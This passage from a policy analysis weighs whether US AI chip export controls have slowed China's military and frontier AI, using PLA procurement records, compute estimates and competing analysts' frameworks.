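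The PLA's needs are harder to judge. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told The New York Times that it was "silly" to think the PLA relied on a small number of Nvidia chips when China had millions of domestic chips to spare. He added that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. That fairly describes a frontier developer's data center, but a laboratory adapting an existing model needs far fewer. Nvidia also wanted to sell more chips to China when it made these arguments.

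The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commission found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that China still had much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of the export controls. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, says the Pentagon's latest report on the PLA describes it as still reliant on American AI chips.

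The procurement records don't establish that the PLA is "reliant" on American chips. Showing that would require finding out what units did when they failed to get Nvidia chips. They needed American chips if they canceled their projects, but if they bought Huawei's and carried on, Huang was largely right about the military's need for Nvidia's chips, even though he was wrong about its trust in them. Costello's remark that the PLA lowered its requirements suggests that some units could manage with less. They may now have to, because Nvidia announced in November that it would stop shipping the H100-generation chips it still had permission to sell to China, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site.

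### From a civilian laboratory to a military unit

The PLA does not have to train its own language models. A company such as DeepSeek trains a model in a large data center and publishes the weights. A contractor downloads them, connects the model to military data and installs it on computers that a military unit controls. DeepSeek doesn't have to agree to this or know about it.

Much of the PLA's AI contracting work goes to private companies. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* that state-owned firms were still the PLA's leading AI suppliers, but that newer private companies and universities had also become important. Close to three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won AI contracts reported no state ownership. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's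 models, and counted dozens of requests for such tools in about six months of 2025.

McFaul and Bresnick describe several of these requests:

- In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate texts, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images.
- Another request was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles.
- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks and defense, that could work with DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
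- A fourth request was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The first of these is ordinary office work, apart from the flight paths and images. The cyber range could be used to train people or test AI agents, but neither would prove that the PLA has used DeepSeek in a real attack. The requests show that military units want civilian models for many kinds of tasks, including some where a mistake could start a conflict.

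This route depends most on American chips at its beginning. Chinese developers released 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China. McFaul and Bresnick therefore argue that slowing civilian developers also slows the PLA. Their argument holds as long as the PLA has no better models of its own, and McFaul and Bresnick know of none. It will weaken if DeepSeek and Z.ai manage to train strong models on Huawei's chips.

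Export controls don't affect models that are already available. An army can keep copying and adapting today's open-weight models for years, and it benefits when other users find cheaper ways to run them. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says open models allow low-cost use of AI in factories, logistics networks and robotics. An army with a large industrial base can use all three.

PLA researchers disagree about how good DeepSeek's models are. Some have argued at military conferences and in journals that the models' efficiency would allow them to run on less advanced Chinese chips, or even on drones. Others complained about varying response times, tests with too few examples and risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The Jamestown Foundation relays their view that R1 is too large for small vehicles and that the "more compact" V3 reasons less well, but both models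 have 671 billion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, these take up 671 gigabytes, far too much for a small drone's computer. A small drone would therefore need a much smaller model with weaker abilities.

### Running a model for half a million users

The PLA would need chips to run an adopted model, and a national shortage might leave it without enough. The number it needs is:

chips = users × tokens per user per day / tokens per chip per day

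No public source gives these figures for the PLA, so they are all assumptions. The calculation is for 500,000 users, about a quarter of China's active-duty forces and several times Maven's estimated user base. The model uses 100 billion parameters per token. An H100 at 10 percent of its peak then generates about 500 tokens a second, or 43 million a day if it runs continuously. Because most people work at the same hours, the calculation has each chip busy only a quarter of the time, which leaves roughly 10 million tokens a day. The last column compares the result with the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China can use in 2026.

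| Use | Tokens per user per day | H100-equivalents needed | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and summaries | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Heavy use by staff officers | 1 million | 50,000 | 1.1% |
| Three or four AI agents per user in working hours | 10 million | 500,000 | 11% |
| About 35 agents per user in working hours | 100 million | 5 million | 109% |

A shortage would hardly affect the first two kinds of use. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) says that Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which amounts to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. If each chip has half the computing capacity of an H100, heavy use by half a million people would take only 13 percent of a year's output. The Chinese government has already told data center operators to buy more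 than half of their chips from domestic companies, so it could presumably also give the PLA priority.

Civilian developers would lose the chips that the PLA took, but this would delay them only briefly. With methods and China's own compute together improving thirteenfold a year, the lag formula gives a delay of one or two days for 50,000 chips and a little over two weeks for 500,000.

AI agents could increase the PLA's demand for computing power. If a headquarters ran dozens of agents per officer to search for software flaws or compare thousands of battle plans, it would compete directly with the civilian economy for that computing power, and the PLA could not have everything it wanted. A smaller model would reduce the amount needed. So would limiting agents to a few thousand specialists, which seems more likely than giving 35 to every user.

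The example also leaves out factors that would increase the PLA's needs. The PLA can't borrow spare chips from a public cloud for its secret networks at busy times, and it would want backups in case an enemy destroyed a data center. Even if these factors made the requirement five times larger, heavy staff use would take about 5 percent of the national supply. Some of the PLA's data centers might be hard to equip quickly in a war, but a chip shortage in peacetime would not leave them empty.

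### What the PLA loses with an older model

If the PLA can get enough chips for most of its own work, chip export controls affect it mainly by limiting the quality of the models that civilian companies train. The leading Chinese models trail the frontier by about six to eight months, and the controls cause only part of that lag. No public study measures how much worse a military performs with a model several months older.

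The loss must differ greatly among the tasks in the PLA's requests. A newer model would save an officer little time on translations and summaries, but it could matter a lot in hacking, where the strongest American models got much further than Chinese ones on AISI's simulated company network. The loss is smallest in computer vision. Bresnick, who supports strict controls, concedes that many vision tasks don't need advanced chips, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect the controls to endanger all of China's military AI.

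The quality of a model could matter more to the PLA than to a better-trained army. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Inexperienced officers may be less likely than experienced ones to notice and question a model that assigns a target recklessly, so an unreliable model could do more harm.

How quickly each military installs new models also matters:

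effective gap = capability lag + PLA installation time − US installation time

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and the PLA takes six months to install a model while the Pentagon takes twelve. The PLA would then be using models only one month behind those in American headquarters (7 + 6 − 12). If both took six months, the gap would be the full seven. The PLA's contract deadlines of three to six months suggest that it wants to move fast, but they don't show how long installation actually takes. Some Pentagon offices have been slow and others quick, so the gap between the models the two militaries use could be larger or smaller than the gap between the two countries' newest models.

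Andrew Lohn of CSET argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn better AI into victory. Bresnick describes export controls as a delaying tactic, and he wants American forces to use the extra time to protect themselves against Chinese AI-enabled sensors, prepare for manipulated data and adopt useful AI faster.

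## How each side judges whether the controls have served their purpose

The US chip rules list military uses they are meant to hinder, but Gupta and Reddie point out that the US government has never set a testable condition for success. Writers on the subject choose their own criteria, and four are common.

| Yardstick | What counts as success | Evidence used | Verdict by late 2026 | What would overturn it |
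|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA capability in the field now | Weapons and headquarters that work worse, or arrive later, than they would have without the controls | Procurement records; cheap drones in Ukraine | Little sign of an effect on narrow systems; some delay for laboratories that wanted American chips | Proof that weapons programs failed or slipped for lack of chips |
| Gap between US and Chinese frontier models | A longer Chinese lag | Benchmarks and government tests | Six to eight months, close to the average since 2023 | A lag that clearly grows under strict enforcement, or vanishes despite it |
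| Total compute available to China | A larger American lead | Estimates of chip production, smuggling and rental | The best result for the defenders, though American companies also spend far more | Smuggling or Chinese production large enough to close the gap |
| Long-run Chinese chip independence | For defenders, China can't make enough good chips; for critics, China keeps buying American ones | Factory output and market shares | Chinese companies are winning their home market but produce far less computing power than Nvidia | Chinese mass production of competitive chips, or a large-scale return to Nvidia |

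Only the first yardstick measures the security rationale directly. The others measure things that may later produce military strength.

The same fact can count as a success or a failure of the controls, depending on what they are meant to achieve. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes the Nvidia chief's October 2025 claim that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea. A defender of the controls who wants China to have less compute would welcome the figure, although it leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

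### Testing military performance directly

Gupta and Reddie accept that compute matters for frontier models. They object to using it as a proxy for danger, because a chip threshold misses small systems that can help destroy a ship and catches large ones that may do no harm. They also think the controls' vague purpose made the policy easy to reverse. Because nobody had specified the danger, the Trump administration didn't have to show that H200 chips had become less dangerous when it approved their sale in December 2025.

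They would first define a weaponized AI system as one that someone deliberately uses, or could immediately use, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make such effects much easier to achieve. The definition doesn't depend on the amount of compute. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets doesn't qualify.

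Benchmarks would then show which systems meet the definition. Each would specify the data, the score, the operating conditions and the hardware. To test target recognition, researchers could run a detector on overhead images, count its hits and false alarms, and repeat the test with degraded sensors or simulated jamming. To test hacking, they would time how long a model takes to produce a working attack on flawed software in a sealed environment. Gupta and Reddie want tests of what a system can do, and they criticize WMDP, an existing benchmark on biological, chemical and computer security, for mostly measuring what a model knows.

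CAISI would design the tests, which would take place in a secure part of the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing. A chipmaker that wanted an export license for new hardware would first have to lend it for testing, and outside researchers would try to build the most capable systems they could on it. If a cluster of mid-range chips was enough for automated vulnerability discovery, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds immediately.

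For narrow weapons, this procedure would probably show that no practical threshold works. Gupta, Reddie and their colleagues trained the warship detector on ten chips from 2016, and a threshold low enough to cover those chips would also cover many gaming graphics cards. The sensible response would be to drop target recognition from the reasons for the controls, which would be useful but would not stop anyone from building a detector.

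For hacking, the independent testing that Gupta and Reddie propose might support part of the export controls, a policy they call a mirage. AISI's simulated attacks are close to this kind of test, and the strongest models complete attacks that weaker ones rarely or never finish. Training those models takes a great deal of compute, which the controls aim to restrict.

They also rely on a weak example, DeepSeek's R1, which they cite as a state-of-the-art model trained on chips that complied with the export rules. DeepSeek's H800 chips had nearly the same arithmetic performance as the H100, so R1 is little evidence of what a company could do with a real shortage of compute.

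Benchmarks would not reveal what the PLA has fielded either, since the tests would use systems that American researchers had built. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could also tune their systems to the tests, and that a central testing body could favor companies with privileged access to it.

McFaul and Bresnick base a different verdict on the PLA's requests for chips and models. They conclude that more American compute would probably strengthen China's military AI, and that the PLA could use it to reduce American advantages at sea and in space. They also acknowledge that their documents don't show how widely the PLA uses American chips. Their evidence supports the view that further sales would help the PLA, but it doesn't show by how much, or how much four years of controls have already weakened the PLA.

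The two sides' judgments are largely compatible, because one is mainly about small, task-specific systems and the other is mainly about language models from civilian companies. The sides disagree about which of these will matter more in a war.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the controls began. With Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, he wrote a Foreign Affairs article, reproduced in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on how to choose a policy without knowing AI's future. It rests on three questions:

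1. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for a long time?
2. Will rivals find it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to copy and deploy what others invent?

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman discuss chip controls in only some of them, so for the others the last column gives their nearest advice.

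| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten controls as far as enforcement allows |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect compute, model weights and talent |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Use controls to buy time, unless China has its own adequate chips |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to block others or strengthen defenses |
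| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls, but avoid hindering American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Share access with partners and keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Expect less from controls, which might even do harm |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Spread American and allied systems widely |

Suppose an official in World 1 decides that superintelligence is not coming. That change alone moves the official to World 5, where the stakes are lower but controls still slow China down. If the official also decides that breakthroughs are easy to copy, the result is World 7, where China can get around the controls by reproducing American technology and the United States should concentrate on getting its systems adopted abroad. The belief about copying, rather than the one about superintelligence, leads the official to doubt the controls.

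The answers partly depend on each other. Sullivan and Feldman note that export controls can make catching up harder. The pace of progress also affects how hard it is, since the same delay leaves a follower further behind when models improve faster.

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to decide which world is most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the most dangerous worlds. They also favor reversible policies. Chip controls are only partly reversible. Washington can lift a ban later but can't recall chips that have been sold, which is a reason to keep the ban when in doubt. But a Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia when the ban ends.

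### The premise of a plateau

In *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, February 2026), Mark MacCarthy uses their framework to defend looser controls. He accepts that a strict blockade might have made sense if delaying China by a few years would let the United States reach superintelligence first. But he thinks that scaling up models has "hit a wall" and that the leading models have become hard to tell apart. If so, under strict controls American companies would lose the top end of China's chip market, and the United States would gain little in return.

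The absence of superintelligence alone would not support this conclusion, because it only moves the United States from World 1 to World 5. MacCarthy also needs his other claim, that Chinese companies can produce comparable models anyway.

Results from later in 2026 contradict MacCarthy's claim of a plateau. When he wrote, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. By July, the two strongest American models each succeeded in more than half of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra also made gains in Irregular's tests. Hacking ability may have improved unusually fast, but scores on Epoch AI's general index have also risen since early 2025. Part of that rise came before MacCarthy's article.

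The claim that models have become interchangeable holds for some coding benchmarks, but not for attacks on real browser flaws, where Kimi K3 fell far behind the leading American models. MacCarthy cites GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), as a model built without American chips. This has some support, since McFaul and Bresnick also mention reports that Zhipu trains on Huawei's chips. MacCarthy also expected the controls to loosen further, but the United States tightened them in November.

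None of this shows that superintelligence is near. Cunningham and colleagues found that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, judged in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) that models can't yet build their successors without human help but may be getting close. MacCarthy's title begins with "if", and that condition may still be true, but the plateau he offered as evidence for it had not happened.

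People who expect self-improving AI soon also see the controls as a way to make time for safety work, a view Rhodium Group attributes to Anthropic and its allies. If such systems are dangerous enough that American developers should slow down, the United States can risk doing so only if China slows down too. The controls would then succeed if they gave the United States a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety. That is hard to reconcile with judging the policy by how far ahead American models are, because using the lead this way would shrink it.

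Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the controls without assuming a plateau. It argues that better algorithms, smuggling and the growing value of small models make chips an unreliable chokepoint. It proposes combining limits on training compute with checks on who uses cloud services and limits on what users can ask of advanced models. The November rule has since added a control on rented compute, which is close to one of these proposals. Better algorithms also help American developers, so they undermine the controls less than Chatham House suggests.

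### Whether the controls built a rival industry

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, judges the policy by the fourth yardstick. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) recalls that five years earlier Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese developers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Uncertainty about American supplies then pushed them toward Huawei, which used the new demand to expand production and improve its chips. Other Chinese companies now make networking equipment and software for Chinese hardware. Castro grants that the controls delayed projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but he writes that "delays are not the same as strategic success" if the final result is a stronger competitor.

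Defenders answer that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before the controls. Allen points to more than $100 billion in chip industry subsidies announced in 2014, and to Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan that aimed to replace imported chips. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Sullivan says that Chinese leaders had made self-sufficiency a top priority before anyone contemplated the controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that the controls make the plan much harder to carry out.

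These dates show that the government wanted Chinese chips, not that anyone was buying them. The 2020 procurement records that Allen cites weaken his argument, because every AI chip in those military contracts was American, five years after the plan appeared. The official goal alone had not changed what even the PLA bought, so losing access to Nvidia plausibly changed private companies' decisions.

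The chip and equipment controls also have opposite effects on Huawei. The ban on selling AI chips gives it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while the ban on selling chipmaking machines limits the number and quality of chips Huawei's manufacturer can make. Castro's argument is therefore strong against the chip ban but weak against the equipment ban. A government could sell China chips while withholding the machines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), although his administration had approved H200 sales.

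The chipmaking machines seem to matter a great deal. Before October 2022, Allen wrote, the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon were perhaps a year behind Nvidia in design quality. In 2026 Huawei's Ascend 950DT was about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. If Allen's estimate was right, the lag in finished chips has grown from about a year to more than four. This is one of the better before-and-after comparisons for defenders of the controls, though it compares one analyst's judgment of designs with the measured speed of a different company's product. The November rule goes further, according to Holland & Knight, by requiring chip factories anywhere in the world to have a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status.

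Castro's remedy is for American companies to compete in China, but he also reports that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers. If Beijing won't allow dependence on Nvidia, as its restrictions on the H200 suggest, American permission to sell can't restore that dependence. His claim that much of China's computing power is unused is also hard to reconcile with the shortages that Tencent and Alibaba described in November, unless the idle chips are too weak or too scattered for those companies to use.

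Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030. The comparison shows why the cause of China's chip drive matters.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: China rents chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: strong enforcement on rented and smuggled chips, and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

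If Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy, strict controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns. If better methods and Chinese compute growth together produce a thirteenfold gain each year, the lag formula implies that going from 5 to 17 adds almost six months to China's lag, while going from 3 to 5 adds a little over two. This assumes that the compute used for each country's best model grows in proportion to its total compute.

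If Castro is right, strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones would have kept it slow. We should then compare the bottom right of the table with the top left, and the American lead is five times in both. Strict controls would still have helped for a while, because Rhodium Group expects them to raise the lead to 12 times in 2027, compared with 7 times under the looser policy. Whether that gain is worth having depends on what happens in those years.

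### What China would have done without the controls

Judging the controls requires comparing China in 2026 with what it would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Critics often compare China with what the controls were meant to achieve, while defenders compare it with what they imagine it would have become.

A comparison with China before October 2022 can't isolate the effect of the controls, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere after the release of ChatGPT that November. Chinese companies would have spent much more on Nvidia's chips, and probably on Huawei's too, even without the controls. The United States had also been restricting sales to Huawei since 2019. A rise in Huawei's chip output after 2022 could therefore come from the controls, the higher demand or the earlier restrictions.

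The lag in frontier models is just as ambiguous. A critic can say the controls achieved nothing, because the lag in 2026 is close to its average since 2023. A defender can say China would have caught up without the controls. The rough estimate based on the two countries' spending supports the defender, since it attributes about four months of the lag, and probably more, to the controls.

China's response to the H200 offer of December 2025 does not show how it would have behaved in 2022 without the controls. China did not rush to buy, which suggests that it wants independence whatever Washington does, but by then three years of controls had made it distrust American supply.

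Sullivan notes that China makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. It built that lead through subsidies and scale, without facing American controls on batteries. This supports the view that China would have tried to build its own chip industry even without export controls. The comparison is limited because Chinese battery makers never had to replace a supplier as dominant as Nvidia, whose software made customers reluctant to switch.

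Both sides also cite smuggling as evidence. FDD argues that a black market proves the controls are having an effect, since nobody would pay a markup for chips they could buy legally. That is reasonable, but the size of the markup and the number of chips smuggled are better measures than the existence of smuggling. If smugglers could bring in every chip that China wanted at 5 percent above the normal price, a black market would still exist, but the controls would have almost no effect.

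### The insurance argument

A critic can fairly complain that defenders of the controls explain away each apparent failure. When a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model, they say it would have come sooner or been better without the controls, and when the PLA fields a new drone, they say the controls were about frontier models. FDD says the goal is to slow and degrade China's progress, but doesn't say by how much or by when, so almost any result short of Chinese leadership would count as success.

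Defenders can reply that the controls are insurance. A family that insures its house and has no fire that year hasn't wasted its money. Sullivan and Feldman's advice to hedge against the worst worlds follows the same logic, since a policy can be worth its cost even if the danger probably never comes. In simple form, the controls are worth keeping if:

reduction in the yearly chance of disaster × size of the loss > yearly cost

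Huang's figure of $50 billion for the Chinese AI market can serve as a high estimate of the controls' yearly cost to the United States, because it is revenue rather than profit and Nvidia can sell many of those chips elsewhere. If a disaster such as a lost war over Taiwan would cost $10 trillion, the controls break even when they reduce its yearly chance by half a percentage point ($50 billion / $10 trillion). The $10 trillion is an assumption, and there is no good estimate of how much the controls reduce the chance of such a war.

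A year without a disaster is weak evidence that there is no danger. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 5 percent or zero. After four years without a disaster, the probability that the risk is 5 percent falls from 50 to 45 percent, and after ten years it falls to 37 percent. Defenders of the controls should therefore become less worried as such years accumulate, but a single one doesn't justify giving up the policy. This calculation assumes a constant risk, while people who expect self-improving AI think the risk is rising.

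The reply addresses only one kind of evidence against the controls. Evidence that Chinese companies could train frontier models at scale on their own chips would weaken the case for chip controls even if the danger were real, just as a family should cancel a policy if it learns that the insurer can't pay. Insurance also doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas Castro thinks the controls add to the risk by strengthening the rival they are supposed to restrain.

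Some forecasts now have dates. Besides Rhodium Group's figure for 2027, there is a CNBC report that less access to Nvidia chips and new barriers to distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relays that report in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to publicize the controls' success. Defenders who accept these forecasts can no longer indefinitely postpone judging whether the controls have worked.

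### Commercial and political interests

Nvidia gains directly from looser controls. By December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in November and been reinstated, was telling Congress that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. He had earlier said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but in a closed House interview on December 1 he acknowledged having seen reports of smuggling. According to CBS News, he answered many of the questions by saying he didn't know or couldn't recall. Two days later, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting profits ahead of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Nvidia denies wrongdoing.

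Anthropic gains from stricter controls. Sullivan and Feldman describe export controls and investment limits as part of an implicit subsidy to the American AI industry, because they raise the value of American and allied companies and steer private capital toward them. The same controls benefit Huawei inside China. The US government has a financial interest in sales because it receives 25 percent of the price under the H200 terms.

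The analysts have interests and attachments too. Castro's ITIF has corporate supporters. Gupta and Reddie's funders include the US Department of Defense and a Berkeley program with industrial partners. Sullivan helped create the policy he defends. These ties are a reason to check their evidence, but they don't show that their arguments are wrong.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that banning sales helps Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that allowing sales would help them. FDD suggests how that may happen: Chinese companies would stockpile American chips, study them and extract knowledge from the sellers. Huang's explanation is simpler and fits Huawei's growing share of the market, while Amodei's fits Beijing's habit of treating foreign technology as temporary. Each executive has predicted the effect that would justify the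 policy his company prefers, which is especially troublesome because there is little evidence to check the predictions against.
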